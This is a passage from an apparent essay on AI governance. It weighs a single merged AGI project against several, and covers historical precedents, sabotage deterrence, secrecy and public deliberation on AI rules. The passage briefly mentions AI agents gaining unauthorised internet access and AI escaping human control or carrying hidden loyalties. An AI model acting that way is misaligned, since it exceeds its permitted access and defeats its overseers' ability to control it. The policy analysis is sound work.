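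In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the model assumes that complete safety is available, that it only slows the team down, and that the team knows the risks and cares about them. Any of these assumptions can fail for a real monopoly. The US Atomic Energy Commission withheld bad news about reactor safety even though it had no domestic rival. The model also counts any working AI as a success, so it leaves out the danger that the winner will use the AI to dominate everyone else.

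Even in the model, adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing technology as well as merging projects.

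*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simulated AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The game was much simpler than the AI industry, but the result suggests that competition can change how people act even if their taste for risk stays the same.

Ending a race between AI companies doesn't require reducing their number. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from the automation of programming to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls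 to about 4%. If one company slows down by itself, the benefit is much smaller, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't estimates of the real risk. His model also leaves out the benefits that consumers lose by waiting. It is useful for comparing the two arrangements, and in it the same three companies are much safer when a single rule binds all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that two rival firms can sometimes hold back without such a rule, and that faster progress in safety makes this easier. But they may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

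Somebody still has to enforce a common rule. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that communities can't do everything by voluntary agreement, and that it takes some coordination by states to protect the most powerful models from theft and limit dangerous capabilities. It would leave most decisions about using AI to bodies with specialist knowledge, such as medical associations. On this view, a central authority can handle a few tasks without controlling the whole technology.

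### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of speed under central control. In October 1939, President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein warning that such a bomb might be possible, but government committees made slow progress for the next two years. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first test took place less than three years later.

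Groves had a huge budget and first claim on scarce materials, so he could build plants that enriched uranium in different ways without knowing which method would work. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, found that their first design for a plutonium bomb would fail, and within weeks the director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around another design. A looser collection of universities and companies could hardly have moved so fast.

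The project was much worse at reconsidering its purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat left after deciding that he had overestimated this threat. Most of the others carried on, even after Germany surrendered.

In May 1945 War Secretary Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the atomic bomb. Its members were officials, businessmen and scientific administrators, and none was serving in Congress. The committee soon recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. In June a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the committee that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. Ralph Bard, a committee member from the Navy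 Department, then dissented and asked for a warning.

A wartime agreement required Britain's consent to use the bomb, and Britain gave it in July. The physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures from project scientists on a petition urging restraint, but it didn't reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. A few insiders heard the objections, but the public and almost all of Congress had no chance to raise any. There was a military reason for secrecy, and nobody can know whether a demonstration of the bomb would have worked. But the people in charge had no special insight into whether to drop the bomb on a city just because they could build one quickly.

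The secrecy gained less time than its supporters hoped. Spies helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, and Bostrom reports that without them it would have taken another year or two. But some of the wartime concentration of power never ended. Every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war, as Sterre van Buuren explains in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

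### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, in May 2020. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but regulators authorised the first one for COVID-19, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Like Groves, the programme's leaders backed several methods at once, choosing six vaccines based on three technologies. They paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Two of the six never won American authorisation, so a programme that picked a single favourite could have lost months.

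The programme's leaders controlled the money and logistics, but they did not decide whether the vaccines were safe. In October the Food and Drug Administration asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. This request, which the White House had resisted, ruled out authorisation before the presidential election. Outside scientists examined Pfizer's data at a public meeting before the agency decided. Without these checks, many more people might have suspected that the vaccine was a political product.

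Warp Speed also depended on other people's work. Universities and companies had studied the new vaccine technology for years, and Pfizer, whose partner BioNTech was German, took an advance order but no US government money for development. Warp Speed's leaders had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then, partly because state and local health departments lacked money and staff. Central funding and planning sped up manufacturing, but getting vaccines to patients required capable local organisations.

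### Which governments handled the pandemic well

Official death counts are an unreliable basis for comparing how democratic and less democratic countries handled COVID-19. In "Political Regimes and Deaths in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic" (2022), Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found that more democratic countries had more deaths per person in the first 100 days, which seems to favour central control. But Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak, writing in *eLife* (2021), compared reported COVID-19 deaths with the total rise in deaths and found large undercounts in several countries, including Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan.

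China's response to Covid-19 shows the strengths and weaknesses of central control. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the disease. Later that month the authorities closed off the city at a few hours' notice. Strict controls then kept deaths very low for almost three years. In December 2022, after protests, the government abruptly dropped most of them, although many old people hadn't had booster doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Network Open* (2023) that ending the controls led to about 1.87 million extra deaths within two months. That is still far fewer per person than the United States suffered over the whole pandemic.

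New Zealand and Taiwan, both democracies, also acted early and kept deaths low in the first two years. A *Lancet* study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another more. It found no meaningful link between infection rates and countries' pandemic preparedness scores. The study couldn't prove that trust caused the difference, but trust is a plausible explanation because a government that can order a lockdown in a day still needs millions of people to follow it. The evidence doesn't show that democracies are generally too slow, or that they generally do better.

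### Emergency power with an end date

A democracy can give someone exceptional power for a limited time and purpose. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator to deal with a crisis, normally for no more than six months. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, which removed the time limit that had protected the Republic.

New Zealand's government acted quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, and others could still examine and correct what it did. In March 2020 it declared an emergency that would lapse after seven days unless the government renewed it. Parliament stopped its normal sittings, but a committee chaired by the leader of the opposition questioned ministers in public. A new law in May gave the government further powers, which would lapse unless Parliament renewed them every 90 days. In August judges ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown had been justified but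 unlawful.

An end date offers little protection if the ruler controls the renewal. A German law of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. By the time it was due to expire, he had banned all other parties, and a parliament of his supporters renewed it. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no fixed end date. That emergency ended in June, but the government declared new ones, over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine, and kept issuing decrees.

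For AI, a comparable power might let an official halt the release of a dangerous model for 30 days, after which only a legislature or court could extend the halt. If the official is wrong, people lose a month's use of the model. A power to take over every AI company is much harder to limit this way, since whoever holds it might gain the means to ignore the end date. Bostrom's black ball would also stay dangerous for as long as people remembered how to make it, so the emergency might never end. The public would therefore need to be able to keep reviewing any power created to deal with it, and to withdraw that power.

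## One AGI project or several

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other American companies are each trying to build AGI. The US government could merge their efforts into a single project, much as the Manhattan Project brought the country's work on the atomic bomb under one general. A merger would stop these companies from racing one another, but it would leave a single organisation in control of what could be the most powerful technology in the world.

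### Plans for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could work for the government as contractors, as Boeing does, rather than be owned by it.

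Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also thought the alternatives were worse. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be a weapon, and he didn't want a chief executive to command it. He doubted that startups could keep out Chinese spies or resist the pressure to neglect safety. He argued that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. But AI could replace many of the people who now refuse such orders, so the state's record may be a poor guide to how it would behave with superintelligence.

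In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the Apollo programme would be a better model. Apollo was also a huge government effort, but it was civilian and public. They think AGI will resemble electricity more than a bomb, so the country that uses it most widely will gain most. Their programme would therefore fund education, energy and research into several technical approaches, none of which requires merging AGI projects.

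The most practical plan came from Gladstone AI, an American consultancy. After a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that data centres relied on Chinese parts that could hide spying equipment. They argued that a national project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start, and operations to disrupt rival projects abroad. They also wanted a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use superintelligence alone. However, the nuclear chain of command lacks this safeguard, because an American president can order a strike without anyone else's agreement.

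So far the government has not done what Aschenbrenner forecast. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May 2026 the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions. Some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it could still come true.

### Public ownership is a different question

In 2026 the debate shifted towards who should own the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would hold half the stock of the largest ones and pay Americans dividends, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026) reported. The government would also get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes the plan.

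In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They argue that the founders of both companies promised to put humanity's interests first, but that market incentives then led the companies to protect their investors instead.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) says the government should take the AI companies now and pay their owners nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. His proposal would face serious legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing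 steel mills without authority from Congress.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both full and partial state ownership of AI firms. He argues that many firms should try different ideas because nobody knows in advance which will work, and that officials who own the firms would choose winners for political reasons. He would deal with AI's dangers through broad taxes and general regulations. Although competition is a good way to discover useful products, it is a poor way to find out which product causes a catastrophe, so Thierer's case depends on how good the regulations are.

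Public ownership of AI companies doesn't require merging them. Under Senator Sanders's plan, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep separate staff, models and safety teams, so each could still find the other's mistakes. But one government could block decisions at both, which would make them less useful as checks on that government. Conversely, a private merger could create a single project that the state didn't own.

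### Racing

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares one project with several. It treats "Western" as nearly the same as American.

A merger would remove American companies' incentive to neglect safety in order to beat one another, though teams inside the project might still compete for money and status. Without a merger, regulation could restrain the companies, and competition can encourage them to expose flaws in one another's systems and publish safety research. Forethought therefore expects a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much.

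The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. If America had a longer lead, it could afford to pause when its AI reached human level and spend the time on safety. Pooling all the companies' chips might lengthen the lead, but China could respond by merging its own projects. In this invented example, a merger saves either country six months:

| | America builds AGI after | China builds AGI after | American lead |
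|---|---|---|---|
| Neither merges | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Only America merges | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Both merge | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Both merge, but bureaucracy costs America 4 months | 22 months | 24 months | 2 months |

If America and China each merge their own AGI projects, America keeps the same lead but everyone has six months less to prepare. A longer lead is also useful only if the government is willing to give some of it up by slowing down, and it might be very hard to pause a project that politicians had created to beat China. Forethought was unsure whether a merger would intensify or ease the race overall, but its best guess was that it would intensify it.

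### Concentration of power

A merger would give one project more chips and researchers than any company has now. It would also remove rival developers, who are best able to notice abuse because they have both the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system and a reason to publicise it. A single project could also keep its best systems for itself, because it wouldn't have to sell them to stop customers from switching to a competitor.

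A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House. A president has limited time and staff, so several projects would each keep more independence. Closer ties would give the project the government's money and legal powers, and leave fewer outsiders who could refuse the government's demands.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. The project could train the basic models and let many companies adapt and sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby, buy media companies or spend money on advertising. But the project's leaders could later ask for such rules to be relaxed, and a government that depended on them might agree. The project would also have no rival to take its customers if it ignored them, so its promise to share would last only as long as somebody could enforce it. Forethought had not seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

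Power might become concentrated even without a merger. One company could pull far ahead once its AI automated most of its research, or training could become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought thinks governments could prevent the leader from gaining overwhelming power by requiring it to sell competitors the models it trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. High training costs also wouldn't necessarily create a monopoly, since two projects that each spent $100 billion on training could both make a profit by splitting $250 billion in sales.

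### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who steals them and has enough chips can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, and it could use the government's best security.

A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence agencies might attack it sooner and harder. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought suggests that a merger would do more to stop terrorists and smaller states than to stop China, which has the skill to mount serious attacks and would have a stronger motive to attack a single project. It also thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

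Critics reply that thieves need to succeed only once, so security is only as good as the weakest project's. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20% chance of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. To match a single project with a 20% chance, each company would have to reduce its risk to about 7%. A merger would make theft more likely only if the extra attacks it attracted raised the single project's risk above 49%.

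The gap would be smaller if one hacking technique worked against all three companies, or if the worst-protected company had a much weaker model. Still, the critics are right that securing several projects is harder than securing one. Forethought itself lists security as one way its conclusion could be wrong.

### The verdict and the critics

Forethought concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because the extra concentration of power seemed worse than the harms it might prevent. It thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

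Some critics think this gives too little weight to loss of control, in which AI escapes human direction altogether. A dictator can use AI to rule only if the AI obeys, and each additional project is another chance for someone to build an AI that doesn't. The unilateralist's curse similarly makes a reckless release more likely as the number of companies grows. Other critics worry more about proliferation, since stolen or copied systems could help many groups make weapons.

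The disagreement depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 5% to 10%. The table adds the two risks and treats the outcomes as equally bad.

| Loss of control with several projects | Total risk with several projects | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% + 5% = 10% | 4% + 10% = 14% |
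| 40% | 40% + 5% = 45% | 32% + 10% = 42% |

Forethought put the risk of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, and admitted that it hadn't modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks the risk is far higher could accept all its reasoning about power and still prefer one project, but only if they also believed that a merger would reduce the risk. That is doubtful if merging would make China go faster. And if the government put a careless person in charge of the single project, there would be no other American project to show that a more careful approach worked.

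### Sabotage

A bid for sole control could also provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country could not safely wait while a rival built superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Threatened countries would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.

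Rival states might start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or bribe an insider. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stalemate mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They think the stalemate already exists and could delay superintelligence if governments maintain it. They warn against a Manhattan Project for AGI in the American desert, which satellites could easily see.

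The threat to sabotage rival AGI projects may be a less stable deterrent than its proponents hope. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking war. It is also much harder to tell how close a research project is to success than to detect a missile in the air, so a government could attack because of a false alarm.

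The argument also applies to separate projects. A private American company on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China just as much, especially if the US government could take it over. A merger increases the danger mainly by putting the chips in one place and making the goal public. The operations against foreign projects that Harris and Harris recommend would add to the danger, because the other side would have to assume that America was already trying to win.

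### Secrecy

Fear of spies and sabotage would push a merged project towards secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, argues in its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would increase the risk of losing control of AGI and the risk that a few people would use it to gain power.

Both risks arise because outsiders can't challenge what they don't know about. If a project's safety plan has a flaw, the scientist who would notice it may work elsewhere and never see the plan. If the project's leaders instruct the AI to obey them personally, legislators and judges can't object until they find out. Secrecy kept most of Congress from learning about the Manhattan Project, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

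Private companies keep secrets too, and OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' unauthorised internet access for weeks before the public did. But a state project could classify its results, and an employee who revealed them might go to prison. Publishing everything would also be dangerous, because anyone could then obtain the weights. A project could instead keep its weights and technical designs secret while publishing what its systems can do, how they performed in safety tests and whose instructions they follow. METR's agreement with Anthropic already makes a similar distinction.

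### A project shared by several countries

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world if AGI quickly led to superintelligence. Whoever ran the project would decide whose orders the AI followed. With a large enough lead, they could use the AI to build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. They might choose to share power afterwards, but nobody could force them to. This argument wouldn't hold if progress were slow or competitors soon caught up, and MacAskill doesn't claim to know how fast progress will be.

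He thinks this danger is a reason to prefer a project run by several democratic governments, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. He would give each country a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country might seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, so that people could design a better one with AGI's help. Countries outside the project would receive benefits and assurances that it wouldn't violate their sovereignty.

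MacAskill would exclude authoritarian countries from formal power, partly because he thinks America would never accept a global democracy. He adds that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while extending the vote from there to the whole world would multiply it by far less. This is a good argument about the variety of views in the project, but it doesn't address the objection that billions of people would live under the project's decisions without a vote.

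His model is Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* offers it as proof that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Members received votes in proportion to their investment. The American member started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members holding at least 12.5%. The founders agreed to renegotiate these interim terms, and the permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40% from 1973.

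Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52%. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project, and no single country would control all of the project's chips or weights.

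With 52% of the votes, America would win any decision that needed only a simple majority, and its partners could never outvote it. For decisions that needed two-thirds, America would also need the support of partners with about another 15%. Its large share of the votes might persuade America to join, while the supermajority rules and physical control of chips and weights would protect its partners. Without that physical control, an American president could ignore a vote.

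Forethought doesn't claim Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Satellites also posed an easier problem, because no member could use the network to conquer the others. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist, but an AGI project meant to end a race would fail if China built its own.

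### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. A government report that March, by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had argued that inspectors alone could never be sure that a country's nuclear programme was peaceful. It proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Anyone else who operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

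Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He insisted that violators be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterward. It also refused to give up its veto.

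In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Each plan would have exposed one side to a risk that the other did not face. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its weapons work while America still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required America to disarm before anyone could check whether other countries were building weapons. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since his scientists were already working on a bomb.

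An AGI project would face the same difficulty if it asked China to stop before the project shared control. Negotiators could break the exchange into smaller steps, with each side opening some data centres to inspection before either gave up anything important. They would also do better to start before one country has AGI, because afterwards its rivals would have to trust it to give up an advantage it already held.

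### When to merge

Several conditions would favour one project and others would favour several:

| Question | One project is better if | Several projects are better if |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | Regulators can't restrain the companies | One binding limit covers them all |
| China | It can't or won't speed up in response | It would merge its own projects or attack |
| Security | Only a single site can keep thieves out | The government can secure every company |
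| Power | Outsiders can inspect the project and stop it | The project's leaders can ignore its safeguards |
| Main danger | Loss of control or proliferation | People using obedient AI to seize power |

A government too weak or careless to regulate three companies would probably also run a single project badly, so a failure of regulation is a weaker argument for merging them than it appears. An international project would reduce the danger of concentrated power if its members could actually stop one another, but reaching an agreement in time would be difficult.

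A government can merge several companies later, but it might be unable to break up a single project that already had superintelligence. Until there is better evidence that only a merger would prevent loss of control or theft, this favours keeping several projects under a common limit. A later merger would need secure data centres, which take years to build, so governments that want to keep that option would have to start building before they know whether they will need them.

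## Citizens' deliberation on AI and how much power it had

If AI companies stay separate under a common limit, somebody has to decide how strict the limit should be. Companies and governments have so far asked members of the public smaller questions about AI, such as how a chatbot should talk about politics or whether a county should use AI to answer its emails. The organisers have nearly always kept the final decision for themselves.

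### An assembly in Snohomish County

In 2025, reporters found that local officials in Washington state had been using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and even draft policy. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, responded by supporting a civic assembly (another name for a mini-public) on how the county should use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), members spent three weekends on the question that spring.

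A nonprofit called Civic Genius ran the assembly with money from five foundations. According to Barrett and Greene, who write about state and local government, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to people on voter and tax records. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people with no permanent address. Members received free childcare and $500 for about 40 hours' work, or about $12.50 an hour, which is less than the state's minimum wage.

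Organisers of such assemblies usually hold a second lottery among the people who reply, because volunteers aren't typical of the population. Suppose 400 people volunteer for 40 seats, and under-30s make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the volunteers. The organisers set aside 8 seats for under-30s and draw them from the 40 young volunteers, who each have a 20% chance. The other 360 volunteers compete for 32 seats, so each has about a 9% chance. This corrects for age but not for anything the organisers didn't ask about. For example, if people who distrust the county throw its letter away, the assembly will have too few of them.

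Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40, but KNKX and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* give 29. Barrett and Greene write that most of a group of 40 eventually participated, so the most likely explanation is that 11 people dropped out. Dropouts can undo some of the balance the lottery achieved.

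Members began by questioning specialists in technology, law and government. They also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to emergency call operators. One member asked why they were there if the county had already decided. Members acted out a call from someone having a heart attack to an AI operator that didn't recognise the urgency. They then drafted proposals in small groups and commented on one another's drafts with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%.

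Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote. According to New America, 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. They included telling residents when AI has helped write an email, leaving final decisions to humans, and creating an oversight board of specialists, residents and county staff. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24. The 80% rule kept a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it allowed any six members to block a proposal.

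Some members thought the organisers had framed the question too narrowly. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said facilitators kept steering people away from discussing the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

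The county council had promised to take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law, but it hadn't promised to adopt any of them, or set rules in advance for rejecting them.

### Measuring how much power people got

The Democracy Levels framework, the scale from 0 to 5 that Ovadya and colleagues devised, offers a way to compare Snohomish with other exercises. To place a process on the scale, an outsider needs different evidence at each level:

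| Level | What the authority hands over | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None, since this is the starting point |
| 1 | A chance to advise | Published recommendations, and a record of what the authority did with them |
| 2 | The drafting of rules that take effect by default | Complete rules, a veto procedure set beforehand, and a record of any vetoes |
| 3 | The final decision | A public commitment, and a legal or technical means of holding the authority to it |
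| 4 | Control over when some binding processes start | A stated trigger, and records showing that the process started when the trigger occurred |
| 5 | Control over the procedure itself | A system of checks that can change how and when such processes happen |

Snohomish was at level 1. To reach level 2, the council would have had to ask for finished rules and say beforehand how it could veto them.

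A high level doesn't make a process democratic. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Ovadya and colleagues put those rulings at level 4, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public. They therefore add a "system card", a set of questions about the quality of the process, the authority's ability to hand over power, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it.

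One of those questions is whether participants learned from the existing authorities, who often know the most about the practical problems. Snohomish does poorly here because the county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. One of the councillors who had sponsored the assembly thought this was a mistake.

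Ovadya and colleagues also suggest that the case for such a process is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and the stakes justify the expense. Their examples include setting the safety thresholds a powerful model must meet before release. AI companies have mostly consulted the public on other questions.

### What the companies asked in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in collecting "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions, Polis-style voting and AI-written summaries of a group's views. OpenAI published the results in January 2024 and set up a small team to continue the work, but didn't commit to following any group's conclusions. Separately, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans which AI risks worried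 them most and passed the results to OpenAI.

The Collective Intelligence Project also worked with Anthropic on an experiment that went further. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded the popular statements and trained a small research model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reported that this model was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed equally well on other tasks.

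Anthropic then used one principle from the exercise to train its Claude 3 models, which it released to the public in March 2024. The principle asks for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. It is rare for outsiders to be able to trace a public suggestion to a product, as they can here. But Anthropic chose which principle to keep, so Ovadya and colleagues put the process at level 1 at most. The process could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them.

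Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran deliberative polls for Meta. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Many were willing to let chatbots act like humans or use users' past conversations, as long as users knew about it. In a second forum in 2024, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. Participants in both forums received briefing materials and deliberated in small groups, whereas those in the Anthropic experiment could only write statements and vote. Ovadya and colleagues still put Meta's forums at level 1 too, because the forums only informed the company's decisions.

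### What they have done since

OpenAI has since moved from funding other people's experiments to surveying people about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI announced that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the revisions.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a fuller account of a study published that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

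The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI chose the requests and language models wrote the answers, so people could choose only among those answers. The model that stood in for the Spec was also trained on earlier data on human preferences, which could have made it agree with people more often than the text alone would justify. Participants never read the Spec, talked to one another or saw the changes OpenAI finally proposed. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits.

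OpenAI tried using both a researcher and an automated system to turn the rankings into proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated system missed. But the researcher's method was slower and would be hard to use with far more participants.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and rejected or postponed others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives examples of each. OpenAI adopted a proposal to clarify that the model may write political content for a general audience about any politician or party. It rejected a request for more political content tailored to particular readers because of the danger of mass manipulation. It also postponed allowing erotica for adults, which many participants supported, until it had better safeguards.

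OpenAI's caution about tailored political content was reasonable. Participants considered each request on its own, and content that seems harmless in one conversation might do harm across millions. But OpenAI had designed the study that way. It could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would.

A follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the reasons people had given and released about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. The public wrote or rated nearly all the criteria. To test them, the researchers used them to score new answers and asked 982 people to rank those answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in only a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, but an average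 is easier to predict because it hides disagreement. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

OpenAI still describes this work as a priority. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, presents public feedback as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. "Control" seems too strong a word, because the company can set aside the results of a survey.

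In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote with comments from outside specialists. Meta joined several other companies, including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, in a Stanford forum where Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. An industry-wide forum makes it harder for one company to shape the question in its own favor, though the companies may share an interest in avoiding some questions.

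### Juries and panels for governments

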